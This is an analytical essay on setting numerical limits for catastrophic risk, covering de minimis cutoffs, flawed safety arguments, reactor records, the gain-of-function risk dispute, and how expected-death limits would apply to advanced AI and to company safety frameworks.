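But the table is based on a constant risk. Suppose instead that the risk is 1 in 1,000 a year for the next thousand years and then falls almost to zero, perhaps because technology has passed through a dangerous stage and become safe. Humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving those thousand years. Its expected future would be about 370 million years, and the multiplier would be nearly four million. To believe that the multiplier is small, one has to be confident that the danger will never pass, not just that this century is dangerous. It is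 hard to see what evidence could justify that confidence.

Using the table to set limits would also reward recklessness. If careless companies raised the background risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year, the cap for every other technology would become about nine times looser.

### Threats from strangers and trips to the shops

Once the cap is as low as 1 in 100 trillion, it is difficult to name an activity that certainly meets it. Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) gives an example of how far-fetched possibilities can determine a decision. A stranger demands Smith's wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike if Smith refuses. Smith doesn't believe the threat, but cannot rule it out. A one in a billion chance of several billion deaths is several expected deaths, which is surely worse than losing a wallet, so by the standard theory of rational choice he should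 hand it over. If he thinks the strike is a thousand times less likely than that, counting the future generations it would prevent more than offsets the lower probability.

The problem can arise without a threat. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* considers a choice between two grocery shops. The road to one passes closer to some diplomatic buildings, so driving there carries a slightly higher chance of hitting an envoy's car, wrecking urgent negotiations and starting a nuclear war. If the extra chance of extinction were 1 in 10 trillion, the trip would add 10,000 expected deaths on Kent's figures, ten times a yearly limit of 1,000. Treating extinction as infinitely bad makes the problem worse, because any positive probability of it is then infinitely bad too, and the allowed probability, L/N, is zero.

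People often defend a cutoff as a way to save time. Smith thinks even a perfect reasoner can benefit from one, because counting every remote possibility can lead to the wrong choice.

But many of these cases have a simpler answer. Greaves observes that helping someone across the road could, by a long chain of accidents, lead to a permanent tyranny, but so could not helping. Since nobody can tell which is more likely, the two possibilities cancel out. A regulator could likewise count only disasters that an activity makes more likely than its alternative does, and would then need no cutoff. This doesn't solve the shopping case, where one road really is closer to the envoys.

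### Where would the cutoff go?

A cutoff also differs from a death limit. Under a limit of 1,000, a regulator counts a technology's 800 expected deaths and accepts them, whereas under the de minimis principle the regulator leaves them out of the total.

In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, the philosophers Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) build on work by Martin Peterson to review several ways to set the cutoff. A fixed number such as one in a million is arbitrary, because it is hard to say why people should ignore that risk but not one that is 0.001% higher. Using the natural level of a risk fails because some natural risks, such as the radioactive gas radon, are serious. Ignoring harm that nobody could later detect makes the cutoff depend on how common that harm already is. If a chemical causes a disease that kills one in 200 of the people exposed, researchers can easily detect those deaths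 when the disease is otherwise almost unknown, but can't distinguish them from chance variation when it already kills one in ten, even though the chemical is equally deadly in both cases.

Peterson preferred a vague cutoff and wrote that nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of 1 in a trillion is negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that whether the risk is negligible depends on how many people run it. It would kill 100 million people in a population of 10²⁰, and 100,000 among Kent's 10¹⁷ future people. A sensible cutoff would therefore have to fall as N rises, which L/N already does.

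### A thousand risks just below the cutoff

Suppose regulators ignore any yearly probability below 1 in a million, and 1,000 separate activities each have a yearly chance of killing everyone that is just below this threshold. Each activity causes almost 8,000 expected deaths a year, which its regulator counts as zero. Together, the activities cause almost 8 million expected deaths a year and have a nearly 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, or about 9% over a century.

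A limit of 1,000 expected deaths would rule out every one of these activities. But if the cutoff were lowered to 1 in 10 million, a thousand activities just below it would each cause just under 800 expected deaths and pass both tests, while their combined risk would still be almost 1 in 10,000 a year. A death limit for each activity therefore also fails to control the combined risk, but it lets the regulator add up the expected deaths and divide a permitted total among the operators. The regulator can't do this with a cutoff, because it counts each activity's risk as zero.

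Lundgren and Stefánsson turn this into a dilemma about who applies the principle. Suppose a chemical gives each of 10 million people a one in a million chance of dying. In a village of 50, the chance of any death is 1 in 20,000, which is below the cutoff of 1 in 10,000 some people have proposed. Every such village may therefore ignore the chemical, yet it will kill about ten people overall and will almost certainly kill at least one. If a regulator instead applies the cutoff to the whole population over time, it has to consider every other risk that people face now or will face later, including chemicals that nobody has invented. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that nobody can do this.

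A regulator could do part of it, for example by setting a small limit on the total risk it ignores and refusing to ignore any more once it reached that limit. It would then have to estimate every small risk, which is the work that the cutoff was supposed to save. Aven and Seif have defended the de minimis principle as useful in practice, and *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) replies to them.

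Someone can also get below a cutoff by describing one risk as several. In one of Smith's examples, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that drilling into a wall will release asbestos, which is equally likely to be blue or brown. With a cutoff of 1 in 15,000, the householder must consider asbestos but may ignore blue asbestos and brown asbestos, because the chance of releasing each is only 1 in 20,000. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith imagines an hour in a quarantine ward with an 80% chance of infection. The chance averages 1 in 4,500 for each of the hour's 3,600 seconds, and a visitor who ignored the risk in every second would ignore the whole danger.

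Always using the most detailed description also fails. Smith describes a pile of 10 million pills, ten of them poisoned and the rest painkillers, with a cutoff of 1 in 5 million below which probabilities are ignored. In the most detailed description, picking each pill is a separate outcome with a probability of 1 in 10 million. Every outcome therefore falls below the cutoff, which leaves nothing on which to base a decision.

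Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that ignoring a risk gives us no reason to avoid it, even when avoiding it has no downside. Two paints for a playground are identical, except that one could give cancer to children with a very rare condition. If the risk is below the cutoff, the paints count as equally good, although the safe one is obviously better.

### Ignoring what would be abnormal

Smith accepts that a cutoff based on probability fails, and proposes one based on how abnormal an outcome would be. He calls an outcome abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A late bus needs one, such as a breakdown or roadworks, but a lucky poker hand doesn't, even if it is rarer. In his theory, a person may set aside outcomes that are abnormal enough and then weigh the rest by probability as usual, but it is also rational to weigh every outcome.

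This deals with the pills, because picking a poisoned one needs no more explanation than picking a painkiller. It also fits a common moral judgement. Most people would drive to a pharmacy for a friend's headache despite a tiny risk of killing someone on the way. But they wouldn't pick a revolver at random from a pile that included a loaded one and fire it at a stranger, however many empty ones the pile held. Picking the loaded revolver would need no special explanation, whereas a fatal crash would.

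Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) reply in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis* that the playground problem remains, because the rare condition could also be abnormal. They add that abnormal illnesses, such as an underactive thyroid, can be cheap to treat, and that the worst dangers, such as extreme levels of radon, are sometimes the most abnormal.

Smith replies that what counts as abnormal depends on the evidence. A traveller with no symptoms and no tick bite may ignore the possibility of Lyme disease, but one who finds a bite may have to consider it. High radon would be abnormal only if the building materials had already passed a test. For the playground, he suggests using ordinary expected value to break ties, which selects the safe paint when the two paints cost the same. But if the risky paint were a penny cheaper, there would be no tie, and the theory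 would still permit using it.

Smith accepts that his theory lets people ignore some extremely severe possibilities, and thinks this is right for the shopping trip. It seems much less suitable for a regulator, because a dam collapse or a reactor meltdown would also need a special explanation, and preventing such events is a large part of a safety engineer's job. Smith can set the threshold so that these disasters count, but Lundgren and Stefánsson object that a threshold people can move to suit each case gives them little guidance.

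The objection that risks add up is also still unresolved. In Smith's example, 20 supports hold up a damaged roof, which will fall if any one fails. Engineers have tested each support, so any failure would be abnormal, and on his theory a collapse is no less abnormal than the failure of a single support. But if each support has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of a collapse is 18%, which anyone moving in should consider. The thousand activities just below the cutoff could all be allowed in the same way if each disaster would need a special explanation. Smith left the problem unsolved in 2022. In *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk* (2026), he replies to critics who insist that risks add up, and argues that reinterpreting his theory can avoid their objections "to an extent".

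## Can anyone show that so small a probability has been met?

A cap of 1 in 8 million a year is useful only if someone can tell whether a technology meets it. The most convincing evidence would be a record without a catastrophe, but that record would have to be extremely long.

If the chance of a catastrophe each year is p, the chance of n years in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n years without a catastrophe, we can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n. Thirty such years give an upper bound of about 10% a year. Confirming a limit of 1 in 10 million a year would take 30 million years without a catastrophe, about a hundred times as long as our species has existed.

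Pooling the records of many sites doesn't help if the sites share one limit. A thousand laboratories build up a thousand laboratory-years of experience every year, but each is allowed only a thousandth of the total probability, so they would still need 30 million years to show that they had met the limit.

Records are more useful for small accidents, which happen often enough to count. An analyst can split a catastrophe into steps, such as a laboratory worker catching a virus and the virus then spreading around the world, and multiply their probabilities. Accident records may support the first probability, but the second usually comes from a model. The case for safety at very low probabilities therefore depends on an argument that can be wrong.

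### When the safety argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. The total risk is

(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose a report argues that a technology has a 1 in a billion chance each year of killing everyone, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the yearly risk is 1 in 100,000 if it is. The possibility that the argument is flawed adds a thousandth of 1 in 100,000, or 10 in a billion, to the just under 1 in a billion from the possibility that it is sound. The total is about 11 in a billion, which raises expected deaths from 8 a year to 88.

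A more precise calculation would hardly lower this total. If the analysts refined their argument until it gave 1 in a trillion, but it was still just as likely to be flawed, the total would only fall to 10 in a billion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a study of black holes at the LHC, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be sure enough of an argument to believe a number that small.

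In their own example, Ord and colleagues give the argument the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, but they assume a higher risk if it is flawed, also 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then just over 1 in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths a year with today's population. A technology that seemed to cause 8 expected deaths a year would therefore exceed a limit of 1,000.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Journals retract only about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model estimates that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although patients' lives depend on them. A calculation can also be wrong because its model is bad, even if the arithmetic is correct. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected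 a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. They had overlooked what one isotope of lithium would do, so the yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Ord and colleagues also tried the formula on the LHC, using a limit of 1,000 expected deaths only as an illustration. With 6.5 billion people then alive, the total probability of disaster could be at most about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments as good as CERN's had a serious error, the chance of disaster given such an error would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument.

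The formula shows only that a safety report can't, by itself, establish a risk as low as the figure it contains. It doesn't show that the LHC was dangerous, since a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety case relied partly on the Earth's survival, which any living observer must observe. They corrected the argument and put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year, lower than the earlier bound.

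An error in estimating an ordinary risk is as likely to make the estimate too high as too low, but an estimate of 1 in a billion has almost no room below it and a great deal above. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that the formula would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Like Greaves, they reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if the paper has a 90% chance of being wrong, the 1 in a billion estimate should rise to about 1 in 10 million.

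A second argument can reduce the risk from flaws if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But arguments that share an assumption can fail together. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Anyone who repeated his calculation with the physics of the day would have made the same mistake, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity.

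### Calculated and actual reactor accidents

Nuclear power is one of the few fields where experience can test calculations of this kind. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor each year. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate there should have been about one core melt. There have been at least five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

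If the five accidents were independent, they would be strong evidence against the calculation, because the chance of five or more when the average is one is about 0.4%. But a single tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. Counting those three as one leaves three accidents, compared with the one expected from the study, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. Chernobyl's reactor was also a Soviet design, while the study covered American ones. The record suggests that the calculated figure was too low, but doesn't prove it.

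Multiplying the failure probabilities of several backup systems gives a very low probability that all of them will fail, but that figure is correct only if the systems fail independently. At Fukushima, the tsunami knocked out many backup systems together.

For some newer reactor designs, engineers calculate a core damage rate of about 1 in a million a year or less. Confirming that rate from experience would take 3 million reactor-years without core damage, or nearly 7,000 years with 440 reactors. So experience can test figures of around 1 in 10,000, but not the lower ones that the industry now offers as evidence of safety. Core damage also need not lead to deaths, as Three Mile Island showed.

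### The dispute over more transmissible viruses

In 2012 two teams, one of them led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, published experiments that made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations might change that, so that health authorities could watch for them and help prevent a pandemic. Critics feared that a modified virus would escape and start one. People often call such experiments gain-of-function research.

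Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk in three steps:

- **Infection:** American records showed four infections in high-security (biosafety level 3) laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory.
- **Spread:** Models gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic.
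- **Deaths:** Past flu pandemics had infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and the new virus might kill 1% to 60% of those infected.

The first two steps put each laboratory's annual chance of starting a pandemic between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Adding the third step, Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year.

Their paper gives the lowest death toll as 2 million, but this must be a slip. Their inputs, 24% of 7 billion people and a 1% death rate, give about 17 million. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, a toll of 17 million gives about 1,700 expected deaths, which rounds to their figure of 2,000. A toll of 2 million would give only 200.

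On these figures, a single laboratory would exceed a limit of 1,000 for the whole field. Lipsitch and Inglesby presented the calculation as an illustration and listed reasons why it might be too high or too low. Laboratories doing this work often take extra precautions, for example, but some countries have weaker standards than the United States. Using records from one American institute, which count hours worked instead of laboratories, they calculated a higher range of 10,000 to over 10 million expected deaths per full-time worker per year.

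### How Fouchier got 33 billion years

Fouchier's *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) starts from the same American records but concludes that an infection at his laboratory would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. His probability is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The table shows where the difference comes from.

| Input | Times lower | Fouchier's basis |
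|---|---|---|
| Rate of infection before special precautions | 14 | Records, counting only viruses and a staff of ten |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination of staff | 3 | Vaccine about 65% effective |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Drugs about 80% effective |
| Less virus released by a treated worker | 100 | Assumption, citing studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | At most one contact instead of about 100 |
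| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Assumption, based on ferret experiments |

The infection records and the measured effects of vaccines and drugs account for a factor of about 200. The remaining factor of 200,000 comes from four numbers that rest largely on Fouchier's judgement. He also thought the death tolls were unrealistic, partly because a virus adapted to ferrets might be milder in people, but he gave no figure of his own. Even if a pandemic killed 1.4 billion people, his probability implies only about 0.04 expected deaths a year.

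*Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) disputes nearly every row. None of the four infections involved a virus, so Fouchier had put the rate for viruses at less than 1 in 2,044 per laboratory-year. By the 3/n rule, no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 680, which is only slightly lower than the 1 in 500 he wanted to replace. Many of those laboratories didn't work on viruses at this safety level, so the proper bound is higher still.

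They called the factor of 10 for sealed cabinets and training arbitrary. They thought a vaccinated and treated worker would be five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. The original records already included many workers who had received vaccines and prompt treatment, so subtracting those benefits counted them twice.

Their best objection is that several of the precautions can fail together. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless or uncontaminated. Sealed cabinets don't protect people in another building, and nobody quarantines a worker who doesn't know they were exposed. Multiplying the factors, as Fouchier did, assumes that each precaution works just as well when the others have failed.

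Lipsitch and Inglesby also argued that Fouchier's doubts about human transmission undermined the purpose of the work. If three out of four ferret viruses were harmless to people, the risk would fall by three quarters, but health authorities who relied on the ferret mutations would target the wrong virus three times out of four.

In *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time*, the biosecurity analyst Lynn Klotz (2015) showed how much expected deaths depend on the chance that an infection spreads. Klotz kept Fouchier's rate of one infection per million laboratory-years and applied it to 30 laboratories working for ten years, or 300 laboratory-years. With a 10% chance that an infection becomes a pandemic and 140 million deaths if it does, the total is about 4,200 expected deaths, or 14 per laboratory-year. Someone who accepts Fouchier's infection rate can therefore get a figure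 hundreds of times higher than his.

Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, answered that only a handful of laboratories did this work and that Klotz had not justified the 10%. But he conceded that his factor of 10 was an assumption needing further analysis, that some of the viruses had no available vaccine, and that safety measures can't stop someone from stealing a virus to release it.

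The record can't show how likely a laboratory infection is to spread, either. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* notes that none of the 11 laboratory infections reported in the United States from 2004 to 2010 passed to anyone else. With only 11 cases, the 95% upper bound on the chance of spread is still about 24%. Most of the infections were also bacterial, so they may not indicate how readily flu would spread.

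### The commissioned study

The US government had paused funding for this research on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses in October 2014, according to minutes from its biosecurity advisory board (NSABB, 2016). The National Institutes of Health (NIH) then paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, for an independent study of the risks and benefits, which ran to about a thousand pages. The study's leader, Casagrande (2016), explained in a summary for the board, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, that the assessment was comparative. It measured how much riskier the modified viruses were than natural ones, but a regulator with a death limit also needs to know how risky the natural ones are.

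Gryphon did estimate an absolute figure. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) quotes the December 2015 draft. Gryphon knew of no infections over 20 years in about 100 laboratories, most of them working on seasonal flu, so it assumed that three had gone unnoticed. That would mean a pandemic from these laboratories every 750 to 5,000 years. Three is a guess, but it happens to match the 3/n rule, which gives an upper bound of three infections for 2,000 laboratory-years with none known.

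Klotz doubted that the record was clean. Many flu infections are mild, and a worker who falls ill may assume the virus came from a child or a fellow passenger. Klotz also suggested some laboratories might have an unspoken policy of not reporting doubtful cases.

Using mostly Gryphon's numbers, Klotz estimated 16.4 expected deaths per laboratory-year for work on transmissible bird flu. Klotz believed Gryphon was wrong to assume that a pandemic must begin with a separate local outbreak. Without that assumption, the figure would be about 820. A limit of 1,000 expected deaths a year for the whole field would permit about 60 laboratories at the lower figure and one at the higher. It would permit none under Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate and more than 20,000 under Fouchier's.

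Accidents are also only part of the risk. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon's study implied a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from American work and found deliberate misuse about as serious a risk. But laboratory records are of little use in estimating how often someone will steal a virus. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, notes that such risks are especially difficult to estimate.

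### American policy without a number

The government lifted the funding pause in 2017 and began reviewing proposals case by case. In May 2025 an executive order again suspended federally funded research of this kind. The NIH notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the steps NIH took in May and June 2025 to carry out the order, including ending or suspending projects.

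The permanent policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), followed on July 20 and bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". The definition covers experiments that could have serious consequences for society and that make an organism more harmful, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, among other outcomes. An independent body must review borderline projects, weighing an assessment written by the researchers and their institution. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and set up the reviews. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November.

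The policy doesn't limit the probability of a pandemic or the number of expected deaths. An experiment has the potential for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they consider it possible and highly unlikely. This test is easier to apply than a limit of 1 in a million, but it can leave out serious risks. If an experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a virus transmissible, experts might well call that highly unlikely. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest figures, expected deaths would still be about 1,400 a year.

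Excluding a whole category can also stop valuable work that would meet a death limit. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and that the country should spend more on safe facilities and training instead. The policy allows the development of essential medical products. It doesn't yet ban privately funded research, although a privately made virus would be just as dangerous.

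### Who has to prove what?

The choice of who bears the burden of proof may matter more than the choice of L. If critics had to prove that a technology exceeds its cap, almost any new technology would pass, because it has no record from which anyone could detect a risk of 1 in a million. Many developers would fail if they had to prove that their technology meets the cap, even if it was perfectly safe.

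*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the larger the possible disaster, the less evidence of danger people should require before taking it seriously. One of its examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after NASA dismissed warnings from engineers who had no large statistical trials to support them. Probabilities in such cases often have to come from rough expert judgement, and waiting for better estimates is also a decision.

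There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on developers once critics have described a plausible way for the disaster to happen. They choose the project, know the most about it and can pay for tests. They can also change the project. If a laboratory can't show that a virus won't escape, it may be able to answer the same scientific question with a strain that can't spread between people. An accident would then kill a few workers at most, and ordinary safety records would be enough to judge the risk.

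When the probability is uncertain, regulators also have to decide which number to compare with the cap. They could use the mean, which weights each possible value by how likely it is to be correct, or a high-confidence bound, such as a value that the true probability is 95% likely to be below.

The 95% bound is usually stricter than the mean. After 30 years without a catastrophe, the bound is about 10% a year, while the mean is about 3% for someone who began by treating every probability as equally likely. But when the main danger is an unlikely flaw in the argument, the bound can be far too lenient. Suppose a regulator is 96% sure that Fouchier's 1 in 33 billion is right and thinks there is a 4% chance that the true figure is 1 in 10,000, the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures. The bound is then 1 in 33 billion, because the regulator thinks anything higher is only 4% likely, but the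 mean is 1 in 250,000. If a pandemic would kill 1.4 billion people, expected deaths are 0.04 a year using the bound and 5,600 using the mean.

The mean is therefore the right number for a limit on expected deaths, provided it includes the chance that the safety argument is flawed. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the 4%, and a regulator who chose 0.4% would calculate 560 expected deaths and approve the work. A cautious regulator could require a project to pass both tests.

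### The reward for a low estimate

A strict cap gives developers a reason to report low numbers. A laboratory whose records show one infection in 500 years can lower its estimate to one in 5 million years by claiming that each of four precautions cuts the risk tenfold. Nobody could check the result against experience, and a rival that admitted it didn't know how well its precautions worked would lose its permit. Even honest developers may do this. Ord and colleagues warn that people who want a particular answer, protesters as well as advocates, tend to build models that give it.

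The same pressure affects the accident records. If every reported infection counts against a laboratory, staff will be tempted to attribute doubtful cases to exposure elsewhere, and the records will undercount laboratory infections. A regulator could penalise concealment much more heavily than the infection itself. The American policy of 2026 partly does this. Researchers must declare whether their work is dangerous, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that it isn't. An institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years over a false declaration.

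Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people with no personal stake to direct the risk assessment. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team estimate the risk and another try to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work. Both would help, but an independent team can still lack the data it needs, as Gryphon did.

A regulator could also refuse to give credit for a precaution until someone has measured its effect. In Fouchier's calculation, that would remove most of the factor of 200,000 and make the estimated risk much higher. More bluntly, the regulator could refuse to accept any one argument alone as proof of a yearly probability below 1 in a million. At L = 1,000, this would rule out any technology that could kill more than a billion people unless its developers had a second, independent argument.

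## What would these limits require of advanced AI?

If AI researchers are even roughly right about the dangers of AI, it would exceed every limit that regulators have derived from other risks. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 who answered.

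A 5% chance spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 2,000 a year. If the outcome would kill all 8 billion people, that is 4 million expected deaths a year, or 4,000 times a limit of 1,000. The table compares the 5% with other limits.

| Limit | Expected deaths allowed a year | Highest chance of killing everyone over a century | How far 5% exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world's road deaths | 1.19 million | 1.5% | 3.4 times |
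| HSE's upper boundary for the public | 800,000 | 1% | 5 times |
| HSE's "broadly acceptable" boundary | 8,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 500 times |
| L = 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 80,000 | 4,000 times |
| Kent's guess about certain deaths | 10 | 1 in 8 million | 400,000 times |

Only the economic models that weigh AI's benefits against its risk accept figures this high.

### How wrong could the forecast be?

The median answer probably implies fewer than 4 million expected deaths a year. People who had permanently lost control of their future might still be alive, so some of the 5% isn't a probability of death. If only a tenth of it is, expected deaths fall to 400,000 a year. The question also set no deadline. If the researchers had the next thousand years in mind, the yearly figure falls by another factor of ten, to 40,000, which is still 40 times the limit.

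Other corrections raise the figure. The 5% excludes disasters that kill millions of people but leave humanity in control. The median also doesn't reflect how high the highest estimates are. Someone who trusts each respondent equally should use the mean of 16.2%, which gives 13 million expected deaths a year. The risk may also be spread unevenly over time. If all of the 5% fell within ten years, expected deaths would be 40 million in each of those years.

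The larger problem is that 5% is an opinion about something that has never happened. Kestin and Soares point out that AI researchers may be biased either way, since they know how hard the technical problems are but have also chosen to work in the field. A sceptic could reasonably give their answer little weight, but even a regulator who was 99% sure that AI could never kill everyone, and gave the median forecast a 1% chance of being right, would calculate 40,000 expected deaths a year. To get below 1,000, the regulator would have to give the forecast less than a 1 in 4,000 chance. This calculation uses the formula for flawed safety arguments, with the sceptic's argument as the one that might be flawed.

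The survey is also old for a fast-moving field, since it predates GPT-5 and Claude 4. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares asked a Harvard audience a similar question before and after a talk by Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. They had chosen to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their answers don't show what experts think. Only ten called themselves experts, and two of them lowered their estimates and none raised theirs.

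The audience's answers are better evidence of how easily such estimates change. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability after an event that lasted about an hour. Spread over a century, the rise in the whole audience's mean equals about 5 million more expected deaths a year. Estimates that can change this much in an evening are much too imprecise to show whether a technology meets a limit of 1,000.

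### Borrowing limits for AI

Several researchers have nonetheless proposed numerical limits for AI. In *Responsible Scaling*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) wanted AI companies to take their thresholds from other industries. The AI company Anthropic had by then divided models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the safety levels of biological laboratories. A model with more dangerous abilities is placed on a higher level, which requires stricter protections.

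In the industries that Anderson-Samways and colleagues examined, the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 or more people ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. They very tentatively suggested that the highest AI level, ASL-4, should begin somewhere in that range, and that ASL-3 should begin at a hundredth of the chosen figure. Anthropic's draft threshold was relative to existing risk. A model would reach ASL-4 for misuse once AI added as much risk in some field, such as biological attack, as already existed without AI. One estimate puts that existing risk at about 1 in 100 a year, which is a hundred times the loosest industrial limit. Because estimates vary, a company could also choose the baseline that suited it.

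An absolute threshold avoids this problem, but the suggested range gives little guidance on extinction, because "1,000 or more deaths" has no upper limit. At 1 in 10,000 a year, expected annual deaths are 0.1 if the disaster kills exactly 1,000 people and 800,000 if it kills everyone. At 1 in 10 billion a year, they are only 0.8 even if it kills everyone. The thresholds also apply to the risk before the company adds any protections, so they determine when it has to act but not how much risk may remain afterwards.

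Koessler and colleagues want to connect limits on risk to the tests that companies already run. Most companies use capability thresholds, which are abilities that trigger extra safeguards, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Testing for an ability is much easier than estimating the probability of mass death, but the danger also depends on how many people want such a weapon and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues would therefore have companies choose an acceptable risk, model the steps by which an ability could lead to deaths, and set the capability threshold at the point where the risk would become too high without extra safeguards.

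For now, they think a risk limit should inform decisions without determining them, because the risk estimates are too unreliable. If a model's estimated risk exceeded the limit, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or carry out more tests. That fits the quality of today's estimates, but it also means that a company determined to release a model could do so even if it exceeded the limit.

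*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes something closer to a death limit. It defines a risk tolerance as the total risk society will accept from AI, preferably stated as probability times severity per unit of time. Any two of the tolerance, the model's abilities and the strength of its safeguards then determine the third. Suppose a model without safeguards would create a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. That is 10,000 expected deaths a year, so at L = 1,000 the safeguards have to prevent at least 90% of such attacks. If the next model doubles the chance, they have to prevent at least 95%.

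When severity is hard to measure, Campos and colleagues would accept a limit on the probability of a specific event. Their example is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They want regulators to set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as happens in aviation.

Much of this had not been done by April 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that companies still mostly used capability thresholds in place of limits on risk. Such thresholds show that a harm is possible but not how likely it is. Nobody had worked out how to add up a model's different risks, or whether one unacceptable risk should rule out the whole model. Counting expected deaths would partly solve the problem of adding up risks, because a biological attack and a loss of control over AI can both be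 measured in deaths. It wouldn't help with discrimination or the erosion of trust, which the paper also includes.

### Has anyone adopted a number?

No AI company or government seems to have adopted a limit on expected deaths or on the probability of catastrophe. Campos and colleagues knew of no developer that had stated its risk tolerance. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, read the safety policies of five companies and found none that stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve safety policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving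 conditions that an outsider could measure.

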